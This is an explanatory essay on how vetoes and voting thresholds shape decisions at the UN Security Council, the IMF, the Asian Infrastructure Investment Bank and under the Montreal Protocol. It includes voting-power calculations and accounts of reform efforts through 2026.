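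Nearly two thirds of the draft resolutions that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025 concerned two subjects. Sievers and Daws (2025) counted 58 vetoed drafts in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*. Nineteen concerned the Middle East including the Palestinian question, and the United States vetoed 17 of these. Another 18 concerned Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them. In most of these cases, a permanent member was shielding a partner.

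Veto counts leave out what diplomats call the pocket veto, in which a sponsor waters down a draft or never puts it to a vote because a permanent member has threatened to block it. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where such threats, open or implied, prevented meaningful action. Nobody has a systematic count of these cases, so a year with few vetoes may reflect either agreement or sponsors giving up early.

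### What a veto leaves in place

The clearest recent case of a permanent member protecting an ally came on 18 September 2025, when the United States voted against a ceasefire in Gaza and the other 14 members voted for it. It was the sixth such American veto since October 2023, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'*. A permanent member's power to prevent action is 100%, however isolated it is.

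When two permanent members disagree, the result can be one that neither proposed. On 30 October 2026, the day before the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara was due to expire, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have wound the mission down over six months. Russia's own draft to extend the mandate won only three votes, and the mission ended the next day. A veto preserves the status quo only when existing decisions remain in force until someone changes them. If a mandate has an end date, vetoing its renewal can end the mission.

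The veto lets a permanent member weaken sanctions without repealing them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Iran, although eleven members supported it. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained binding on every state, but according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the committee overseeing them had no chair and could not work. A Russian veto in 2024 similarly ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Britain also accused Russia of receiving Iranian drones and North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine. If that is true, Russia's vetoes protected Russia as well as its partners.

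The sanctions on Iran returned through a clause designed to get round the veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, let a party to the deal report a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this "snapback", states that wanted sanctions relief could not use a veto to keep it. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and Russia and China could not block it. Russia and China say that the three had no right to use it and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The clause restored the sanctions on paper, but creating a panel to monitor them needed a new vote.

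### Repairs inside the existing Charter

Because amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, other states have tried to discourage vetoes or work around them.

The oldest way around the veto is the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in 1950 to get past the deadlock over the Korean War. When a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly may take up the matter and recommend measures, including force. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no one can veto the referral because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also start the process. The Council has started it eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly five times, by Security Council Report's count. The Assembly has recommended force at most once, in 1951 over Korea.

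The results of General Assembly resolutions have depended on whether willing states could act without the cooperation of the state targeted. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe had created one by May 2023. In December 2024 the Assembly demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza, but nine months later the Security Council was still voting on one.

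Assembly resolution 76/262 of April 2022, which Liechtenstein promoted, is more modest. It requires the Assembly to debate the situation within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already in an emergency session on the same subject. The state that cast the veto is first on the list of speakers. It does not have to speak, but by early 2026 every vetoing state had done so. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 sponsors, perhaps because Russia had just vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine and the debates would embarrass it most.

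The Assembly had used the procedure 15 times by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*, which says the procedure is meant to make vetoes more politically damaging and eventually discourage them. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows that permanent members vetoed 15 drafts in the four and a half years before the resolution. With the vetoes of 2026 added, they vetoed at least 20 in the four and a half years after it. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran account for much of the rise, and there might have been more vetoes without the debates. In this rough comparison, any deterrent effect is too small to show in the totals.

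France and Mexico started a voluntary code in 2015 under which permanent members would not veto draft resolutions that aim to stop mass atrocities, and 107 states now support it. A group of smaller states launched a similar code the same year, which 130 states support. Among the permanent members, only France supports the first code, and only France and the United Kingdom support the second. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989, so the codes would change their behaviour less than that of China, Russia or the United States.

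### The reform talks in late 2026

The Assembly has negotiated over the Council's structure since 2009. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, members promised to "intensify efforts" to agree on the future of the veto, including limits on its use. Two years later, UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) still called reform "a work in progress". The Assembly met on 10 November 2026 to discuss Russia's veto on Western Sahara, and many delegations regretted the end of the mission, according to García's *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (2026). The day ended without a decision on the territory.

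Some states want to abolish the veto or confine it to certain subjects, which the five permanent members would have to agree to. Others want more permanent members. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for six new permanent seats, two of them for Africa. The African states' common position is that the veto should be abolished but that, as long as it exists, new permanent members should have it too.

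Giving new permanent members a veto would reduce the Council's ability to act far more than enlarging it without new vetoes. The largest Council under discussion that SCProcedure describes would have 27 members and need 15 votes to pass a resolution. With the present five vetoes, its capacity to act would be about 2.3%, against 2.6% today. If six new permanent members also had a veto, it would fall to about 0.05%.

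## Weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot pay for their imports or foreign debts. The United States has always been able to block the Fund's most important decisions alone, although no clause in the Fund's treaty gives any named state a veto. The 191 members hold different numbers of votes, and the United States has 16.49% of the total. Some decisions need 85% of the votes, and the other 190 members together have only 83.51%.

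### How a member gets its votes

Each member has a quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. The IMF counts quotas in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit of account whose value follows a basket of five currencies. A member's quota limits how much it can normally borrow and sets its share when the Fund creates new SDRs for members' reserves. Each member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

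Basic votes make up 5.502% of the total, according to *A Challenging Imperative*, a report for Boston University by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025). The weights that Petróczy lists add up to about 5.04 million votes, so each member gets about 1,452 basic votes. China's quota of roughly SDR 30.5 billion gives it another 304,829, for a total of 306,281. Nauru, a Pacific island state, has 1,480 votes, all but 28 of them basic.

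Basic votes therefore matter a great deal to Nauru but hardly affect China. They also slightly reduce the largest members' share of votes, so the United States has 17.4% of quotas but 16.5% of votes. Basic votes made up 11.3% of the total in 1944, and their share had fallen to about 2% before a reform agreed in 2008 raised it again.

### Which decisions need which majority

The IMF's treaty, the Articles of Agreement, sets a higher threshold for decisions that change members' money or power.

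| Required majority | Examples | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approving a loan, choosing the managing director | Half of the votes cast |
| 70% of all votes | Setting the interest charged on loans, suspending a member's voting rights | Just over 30% of votes |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member | Just over 15% of votes |
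| 85% of all votes and three fifths of the members | Amending the Articles | Just over 15% of votes, or 77 members |

Many of these decisions do not bind a state against its will. A member's quota, for instance, changes only if that member consents. But an amendment to the Articles binds all members once enough of them have accepted it. Only changes to a few provisions, such as the right to leave the Fund, need every member's acceptance.

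Amendments need a double majority, one of votes and one of member states. Either requirement can hold up an amendment, as happened with two that members proposed in 2008. One increased basic votes, and the other widened the Fund's power to invest its money. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* lists when each state accepted them.

Each amendment needed acceptance by 113 members holding 85% of the votes. The amendment on basic votes had 113 acceptances by late January 2011, but those states held only about 84.5% of the votes. The Czech Republic, with 0.38%, raised the total to 85.04% a month later. The investment amendment reached 85% on 24 January with only 109 acceptances. The last four it needed came from Samoa, St Kitts and Nevis, Tonga and Gabon, which together held 0.13% of the votes. Saudi Arabia, with 3.16%, had not accepted the amendment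 on basic votes when it took effect, but was bound by it anyway.

The count of states lets small members jointly block an amendment, which they could not do under the weighted count alone. The 77 smallest hold no more than about 5% of the votes, yet they could stop any amendment if all of them withheld acceptance, by agreement or by inaction. The United States can block an amendment alone.

### How the top threshold rose

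In 1944 the highest general threshold was 80% of the votes. The United States had about a third of the votes when the Fund opened, so it could have blocked decisions even under a much lower threshold. The negotiators gave the largest members a direct veto over one decision, a uniform change in all members' exchange rates, by requiring the approval of every member with at least a tenth of total quotas. In practice this meant the United States and Britain.

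The 85% threshold first appeared in a 1969 amendment, which applied it to creating SDRs and to general increases in quotas. The six members of the European Economic Community had pressed for it because they held about a sixth of the votes between them and wanted the same power to block these decisions that the United States had. The United States held more than a fifth of the votes, so it did not need the higher threshold at the time.

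A further amendment, in force from 1978, extended the 85% rule to most other major decisions, including amendments to the Articles. By then the American share of votes was close to a fifth and falling, so the United States would soon have lost its veto under an 80% rule. In 2009 its share was 16.74%. The higher threshold thus preserved the American veto as the share fell, although European governments had asked for the first increase for their own reasons.

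### What 85% gives the United States

Petróczy calculated each member's normalised Banzhaf index, its share of all the critical positions in the body, at thresholds from 50% to 87%.

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | Brazil | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.22% | 0.29% |
| Index at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.05% | 0.27% |
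| Index at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.58% | 0.48% |

The last row gives the United States no more power than Germany, despite its veto, because of which coalitions the index counts. If every state votes by tossing a coin, a coalition hardly ever reaches 85% of the votes, and one that does usually exceeds the threshold only slightly. A coalition with 86% fails if the United States leaves, but also if Japan, Germany or any other member with more than 1% leaves. The United States is critical in every winning coalition and Germany in almost every one, so after rounding they have the same index.

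The 2008 amendment on basic votes took effect with 85.04% of the votes, just above the required 85%, so any state that accepted it and held more than 0.04% could have delayed it by declining to.

The difference between Japan and the United States matters when a proposal has broad support. If every member except Japan votes for a quota increase, it gets 93.86% of the vote and passes. If every member except the United States votes for it, it gets 83.51% and fails. The index treats each member's vote as a coin toss, which would very rarely produce such lopsided results. But they are common in a body that seeks wide agreement before it decides, so the index is a poor guide to the veto.

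Coleman's separate measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it describe the American position better. The next table gives approximate values calculated from Petróczy's weights, assuming that the combined yes votes of the other 190 members follow a bell curve. This method reproduces Petróczy's figure of 26% for the capacity to act at a 58% threshold.

| Threshold | Capacity to act | US power to prevent action | US power to initiate action |
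|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 58% | 26% | 96% | 34% |
| 70% | 2.5% | Over 99% | 2.6% |
| 85% | Under 0.01% | 100% | Under 0.01% |

Under a simple majority the United States would already decide the outcome in three quarters of all voting patterns. An 85% threshold raises its power to prevent action to 100% but removes nearly all its power to get anything adopted. The figures for 58% and 70% depend on the assumption that each member is equally likely to vote for or against, and a proposal that everyone else supported would pass at either threshold. Only the 100% figure holds however the others vote, as with the Security Council veto.

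Brazil and Luxembourg have higher voting power indices under an 85% majority rule than under a 50% rule, but their larger shares are of a power to decide that is close to zero at 85%.

The veto may help explain why the Trump administration has stayed in the Fund after leaving 66 other international bodies. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* suggests that the American voting share makes the Fund attractive to Washington. However, a veto can only block decisions, such as changes to quotas, and most of what the administration has recently obtained from the Fund did not depend on an 85% vote. The Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and it appointed the Treasury secretary's former chief of staff to its second-highest post.

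### How the weights freeze

The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, partly to keep them in line with members' places in the world economy. Two rules make this realignment difficult. A member's quota cannot fall without its consent, so shares can shift only through a general increase that gives some members more than others, as the Center for Global Development's *IMF Reform Proposals* points out. Any such increase needs 85% of the votes. The economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, described the result as "veto power is used to protect veto power".

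The 2010 reform shows how long the process can take even when the American government supports a change. In December 2010 the Board of Governors, in which every member has a seat, agreed to double quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies. The increase could take effect only if members also amended the Articles to change how they choose the Fund's executive directors. This gave the United States a second opportunity to block the reform, because the American government needed approval from Congress to accept the amendment.

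Congress did not act until December 2015. On 14 December, 21 members had still not consented to their own quota increases, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2016). The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, and members that had consented could then pay.

The reform reduced the United States' voting share by only about a quarter of a percentage point and left its veto intact, so a wish to protect the veto cannot explain the five-year delay. Many members of Congress objected to the Fund's lending or to the money at stake. A state's blocking power may thus pass to a legislature that took no part in the negotiations and can block a decision by not voting on it.

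In December 2023 the governors agreed on another increase, of 50%, under the 16th General Review of Quotas. This time they raised every quota in the same proportion, which left shares unchanged and avoided an argument over who would lose. But this increase too needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas, and therefore of the United States.

In November 2025 the Executive Board extended the deadline for consent to the quota increase by six months, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had still not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the Fund and the World Bank. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic at the time that Congress would approve it, as Fitzgerald reported in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to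 drop* (2026). A paper on a further extension followed in May 2026.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote at the Fund's annual meetings in October 2026 that the administration was still working to secure approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. On 17 October the ministers who advise the Board of Governors again promised to speed up the process, according to PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026).

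The delay also holds up the 17th review, which is supposed to deal with shares. Brazil has pressed for progress, but the next stage has to wait for the 16th review, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). In 2024 the ministers promised possible approaches to realigning quotas by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted that they later postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles.

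The IMF's ministerial committee endorsed those principles in April 2026. Under them, shares should better reflect the world economy, but reforms should be gradual and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The principles set no threshold for excessive change. The members have also agreed to work on a new formula for calculating quotas, and Bessent wants any realignment to wait for it. According to the Boston University report, adopting a new formula also takes 85% of the votes.

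### What the formula would do

The present formula dates from 2008 and gives each member a calculated share of quotas:

(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest members, and a final step rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

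The formula only guides negotiations, and actual quotas have drifted away from it. Colodenco and colleagues simulated redistributing all quotas strictly by the formula. The United States would fall to 13.99% of the votes and lose its veto. China would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, still too little for a veto of its own.

Under the formula, developing and emerging economies other than China would lose 0.25 percentage points of quota as a group, and the poorest quarter of members would lose 0.59 points. Besides China and India, the countries that would gain the most include Switzerland, Singapore and Luxembourg, because the formula rewards large flows of money across borders. The report therefore proposes giving GDP a weight of 85% and increasing basic votes.

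Colodenco and colleagues treat full redistribution as impossible for now. They argue that a feasible reform has to preserve the vetoes of the United States and of Europe as a group without giving China one. But they also note that the Fund normally applies the formula only to new quotas, which shifts votes much less. If members had distributed the whole 50% increase of 2023 by the formula, the United States would have 16.5% of quotas and about 15.7% of votes, enough to keep its veto, and China would have about 8.7% of votes. On the same figures, the Fund could more than double quotas in this way before the American share of votes fell below 15%.

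The American veto therefore does not fully explain why shares did not move in 2023. Japan and several European countries would have lost share, and the United States may also not have wanted China's share to grow. China's increase of more than two percentage points might now count as "excessive change".

With 13.99%, the United States could no longer act alone to block a decision that needs an 85% majority, but it could do so with one partner. Japan, whose quota share under the formula would be 4.34%, would be more than enough. In disputes with China, the United States could usually expect to find an ally.

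Other states are closer to a joint veto than the debate about the formula suggests. Brazil, Russia, India and China now have 13.52% of the votes, which is too little to block a proposal. Indonesia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia later joined them in the diplomatic group BRICS, and the eight together have 15.73%, which is enough. These governments disagree about a great deal, so they could block only proposals that all of them dislike.

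### China's blocking minority at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the 2010 IMF reform still needed approval from the US Congress. Commentators often connect the two, though China also had savings to invest and construction firms looking for work abroad. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 and lends for projects such as railways and power lines.

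Major decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank need a "super majority" of two thirds of the governors, who represent one member each, holding three quarters of the votes. These decisions include electing the president, increasing the bank's capital and amending its charter. China has about 26.5% of the votes, so it can block these decisions on its own. India, the next largest member, has less than 8%.

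| | IMF | AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member and its share of votes | United States, 16.49% | China, about 26.5% |
| Highest general threshold | 85% of votes | 75% of votes and two thirds of governors |
| Blocking minority | Just over 15% | Just over 25% |
| Basic votes, as a share of the total | 5.502% | 12% |

In both the IMF and the AIIB, the largest member's voting share is only about 1.5 percentage points above the share needed to block a decision. The AIIB's 75% threshold lets China block alone, as an 85% threshold would, but makes it harder for groups of other members to do so. The AIIB can thus protect its leading state with less loss of its capacity to act. The IMF could not adopt a 75% threshold without ending the United States' veto, because the US share is too small to block decisions at that level.

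Chinese officials said in 2015 that they were not seeking a veto and that China's share would shrink as other countries joined. A decade later its share is still above 25%. The most likely way for it to fall much further is an increase in the bank's capital, which China can block.

### Remedies

One proposal is to lower the IMF's top threshold from 85% without changing the weights. Petróczy finds that members' voting power matches their share of the votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States has a voting power index of 16.93%, almost the same as its vote share, and every member's index is within about 3% of its share in relative terms. The capacity to act is 26%, thousands of times higher than at 85%.

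Proportional voting power would not reassure a government that mainly wants to avoid being outvoted. If decisions required 58% of the votes, a blocking minority would need more than 42%. The Group of Seven (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) has 41.24%, so all seven together would narrowly fail to block a decision that everyone else supported. They could block it if the threshold were 59%.

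A double majority would address a different complaint, that a few rich states can carry an ordinary vote. The political scientists Rapkin and Strand, in a 2006 proposal cited by Petróczy, would require a majority of members as well as a majority of weighted votes. If this replaced the 85% rule, the capacity to act would be a little over a quarter, by the same rough method as above. Small states could block decisions together, as they already can on amendments, but the United States would lose its veto. If members instead kept the 85% rule and also required a majority of states, the United States would keep its veto and decisions would become even harder to reach.

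Either change requires an amendment to the Articles, which the United States can block. To accept either, it would have to believe that it would gain more from a Fund able to act than it would lose by giving up its veto, and Congress would have to agree.

The other members could avoid this problem by promising that, without American consent, they would not call a vote on any decision that needs an 85% majority. In return, the United States would let its share fall below 15%. The Articles would stay as they are, and shares could follow the world economy. The Fund has some experience with unwritten rules like this. Since 1946 the managing director has always been a European, under what Colodenco and colleagues call a "gentlemen's agreement" that appears nowhere in the Articles.

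That custom has survived partly because the United States and the European governments together had the votes to enforce it. A promise to protect the American veto would have to last after the United States had lost the votes to defend it, and a later government could break it in a crisis, when the veto would matter most. China, with 13.84% under the formula, could also reasonably ask for the same promise. Members would then need both states' consent before any major vote, although the written rules would give neither a veto.

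## Double majorities under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol the United States has one vote out of 197, with no extra weight and no veto. The other parties could vote to require it to stop producing a chemical years earlier than it had agreed to, and the change would not need the Senate's consent. The protocol's voting rule protects groups of states, and which groups it protects has changed since 1987.

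The protocol controls chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and plastic foam and to clean computer chips. These gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. A schedule for each group of chemicals limits what a party may produce and consume, usually as a percentage of its level in an earlier year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The protocol's term for a change to a schedule is an *adjustment*.

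### How an adjustment becomes binding

Article 2(9) lays down the procedure, after a scientific review under Article 6.

1. At least every four years the parties assess the controls with the help of expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. They convene the panels at least a year beforehand.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
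3. At the meeting the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote "as a last resort". The adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting.
5. The treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after the notice circulates, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision sets another date.

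This is the current procedure, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which includes changes up to 2018. A party that dislikes the result cannot opt out. The protocol does allow opt-outs on a less central matter, the lists of products that parties must not import from non-parties because they contain the chemicals. A party that objects to a list need not apply it. Gallagher saw this opt-out as a weakness and suggested, as one remedy, letting a majority adopt the lists, much as it can change the schedules.

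Adjustments have made large changes. The 1987 text required industrial countries to cut CFCs to 80% of their 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. The adjustments of 1990 replaced this with limits of 50% in 1995, 15% in 1997 and zero from 2000. The schedule now in the protocol set limits of 25% in 1994 and zero from 1996. Binding decisions thus replaced a 50% cut with a ban, apart from essential uses and some production for developing countries. Other adjustments are minor. For example, UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records a 1995 reduction, from 0.7 to 0.6, in the figure for how strongly the pesticide methyl bromide depletes ozone.

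The London meeting of June 1990 used both of the protocol's procedures, adopting adjustments for the chemicals already under control and an amendment that added new ones. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took more than two years, entering into force on 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

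### The 1987 rule

The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), also required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, but those in favour had to represent at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Parties that did not vote still counted towards total consumption, so a large consumer made the consumption requirement as hard to meet by staying away as by voting no.

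The United States used a little under 30% of the world's CFCs in the mid-1980s, so it could have blocked an adjustment only with partners that used somewhat more than another 20%. Developing countries accounted for less than 16% of consumption, by Gallagher's figures. Even if they had made up two thirds of the voters, they could not have passed an adjustment without some of the large consumers.

Robert Reinstein was the chief American negotiator for the article that contains the rule. In an oral history for ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he said that the main negotiators were the United States and the European Community, and that developing countries "basically were absent". It is unclear which side proposed the consumption test, but it suited both because they were the largest consumers.

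The Community wanted the treaty to limit only production, while the United States wanted it to limit consumption. The Community exported about 40% of what it made, so under a production limit its producers could have met European demand by cutting exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European official worked out a compromise that limited both. Neither could depart from his instructions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it. A voting test based on production would probably have given the Community more weight than the one the negotiators chose.

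The 1987 text set a stricter test for changing the 50% cut due in 1998. The cut would happen automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. States with just over a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place even if every other party wanted to change it. The 1990 adjustments removed both this clause and the target.

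Whether the protocol took effect also depended on consumption. Article 16 set 1 January 1989 as the starting date, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified and that they represented at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. This protected large consumers from having to cut production while their main competitors stayed outside. States that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could also have kept the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The amendments of 1990 and 2016 needed only 20 ratifications, with no minimum share of consumption.

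### China, India and the new rule

By June 1990 the protocol had 60 parties, which accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the agency's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, told the London meeting that a hundred UN members had still not joined, and that two of them together had over a third of the world's population. He did not name the two, but only China and India fit.

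China and India used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals at the time but were likely to use far more as they industrialised, which could have undone the cuts elsewhere. Under the 1987 rule, each would have joined with one vote and very little weight in the consumption test.

In London the developing countries mostly asked for money and technology. Several wanted a fund under the direct authority of the parties, run by an executive committee. One "major potential contributor", probably the United States, agreed to a fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the protocol.

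The meeting adopted the whole package by consensus, including the tighter schedules, controls on new chemicals, a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, and the new voting rule. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that the parties replaced the wording on half of total consumption with the two group majorities.

India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns, so she would recommend it to her government. China's representative also promised to recommend ratification. Neither singled out the voting rule, so their statements do not show how much it mattered to either country compared with the funding. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

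The official report names no state as the sponsor of the new rule. Gallagher, who was in London as a legal adviser to the Australian youth delegation, attributes it to a new concern for developing states that consumed little. That is probably right, but the industrial states also benefited. The amendment applies the same double majority to the Fund's budget and to each state's share of it. Only industrial states have to contribute, and without a majority of their own they could have been outvoted on the size of their payments as more developing countries joined.

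The large consumers gave up the most influence. Under the old rule, the United States had nearly 60% of the consumption share needed to block an adjustment, but under the new rule it had one vote in a group of about 30.

### Who can block an adjustment now

Wikipedia's *Montreal Protocol* lists 197 states and the European Union as parties. The Union has no vote of its own but can cast its members' votes. About 148 of the states are Article 5 parties, including China and India, and about 49 are not. If all the states voted, the numbers would be as follows.

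| Test | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all 197 states | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of the 148 Article 5 parties | 75 | 74 |
| Majority of the 49 other parties | 25 | 25 |

The smallest group that can block an adjustment is therefore 25 industrial states, or 13% of the parties. The United States would need 24 other industrial states to join it, and a vote from Monaco or San Marino would count as much as one from Japan. The numbers fall if some states are absent or abstain, because the tests count only parties present and voting.

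The European Union is a partial exception. Its 27 members all belong to the second group, where 25 no votes are enough to block an adjustment, so they have a joint veto if they vote together. The parties did not plan this in 1990, when the European Community had 12 members. About 29 industrial states attended the London meeting as parties, so the Community would have needed three partners to block an adjustment. It gained the veto later by enlarging, without any change to the protocol.

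The same arithmetic has made the Article 5 half of the double majority redundant. Defeating an adjustment among the Article 5 parties takes 74 votes against it, but 66 votes against it from any parties are enough under the two-thirds test. The Article 5 majority stops mattering once these parties outnumber the others by two to one. In London the 53 states attending as parties included about 24 developing countries, so 12 of them could have blocked an adjustment under the new rule, while the two-thirds test alone would have required 18 votes against. The double majority now gives extra protection only to industrial countries, although it was meant to reassure developing ones if Gallagher is right about the motive.

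The power to prevent action again depends heavily on assumptions. If every state tossed a coin, an adjustment would pass about one time in a million, and most of the coalitions that passed one would have barely 132 votes. The United States, like any other party, could therefore defeat about 35% of those coalitions. If every number of yes votes were equally likely, it could defeat about 1%. The 1% figure is the better guide for a body that seeks consensus first, since a proposal that comes to a vote will usually have broad support.

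### What protects a single powerful state

The United States can be outvoted, so its protection has to come from other parts of the treaty, most importantly the limited scope of the binding vote. Parties can vote to tighten or loosen the schedule for a chemical the protocol already controls, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The 1987 text was less clear on this point. It referred new chemicals to the amendment procedure but added that a decision "shall become effective" once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it, which could have made ratification unnecessary. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. The London meeting therefore narrowed what the binding vote could cover while also removing the large consumers' protection within that vote.

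A state that refuses an amendment still faces trade restrictions. Since the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, and the other parties must not trade the chemical with it.

Exemptions also help make binding decisions acceptable to powerful states. The London adjustments banned halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 2000, but let the parties permit essential uses that had no adequate alternative. Reinstein recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep using halons in military aircraft.

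At least a year normally passes between the circulation of a proposed adjustment and the date it becomes binding, which gives a government time to prepare or bargain. The parties must also base the adjustment on a scientific assessment, so a majority cannot easily surprise a state with a decision about its industry.

As a last resort, a state can withdraw once four years have passed since it took on its first CFC limits, and withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. A government that gave notice as soon as it saw an unwelcome proposal would leave at about the time the adjustment took effect. If it waited for the result of the vote, the adjustment would bind it for roughly six months. Either way, it would then face the ban on trade with non-parties. Reinstein said that the ban was meant to stop states from gaining commercially by staying out, and that the parties never had to impose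 it because everyone eventually joined.

Developing countries have their own safeguard. A party that cannot meet its obligations because it has not received enough money or technology can notify the secretariat. Until the parties have met to consider the matter, they cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it, although the adjustment still formally binds it. They can extend this protection at the meeting.

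### Has anyone ever voted?

The parties have probably never used the double majority to adopt an adjustment. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties adopted the first by consensus, according to the report of the London meeting. The list does not record how they adopted the others, but there is no known case of a vote on an adjustment, and commentators usually describe the protocol as working by consensus throughout.

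The London meeting also shows how consensus can delay action. Many industrial countries wanted to end the use of CFCs by 1997, but the parties settled on 2000. A group of governments then declared that they would stop by 1997 anyway, and the European Commission said it had accepted the slower schedule reluctantly. The countries that wanted the earlier date could have demanded a vote, but they would have needed states with half of all consumption on their side. Two years later the parties brought the date forward to 1996, so these countries lost little by waiting.

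If nobody has used the voting rule, its effect has to come from what negotiators expect to happen if consensus fails. A state that objects alone knows that the others could outvote it, which may make it settle sooner. The European Union's members know that nobody can outvote them as a group. It is hard to tell how far these expectations have shaped the adjustments, because governments bargain in private and the official reports mostly record the outcome.

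A vote in the early years might also have led a defeated minority to dispute which voting rule legally applied. The new rule was part of an amendment, so it bound only the parties that had ratified it, and some had not yet done so when the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992.

### Changing a number under the Kigali Amendment

In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol. HFCs, which manufacturers had adopted as a substitute for CFCs, do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which entered into force on 1 January 2019. The United States did not ratify the amendment until October 2022, so the limits on HFCs did not bind the country until January 2023, although Congress had ordered a similar reduction in 2020.

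The limits count HFCs by their effect on the climate. Each gas has a *global warming potential*, which is the warming a tonne of it causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, has a value of 1,430, so using 1,000 tonnes of it counts as 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The parties can change a global warming potential without another amendment. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) adds these values to the list of things they can adjust under Article 2(9) and leaves the voting rule unchanged. A new value would therefore bind every party to the amendment without a new ratification.

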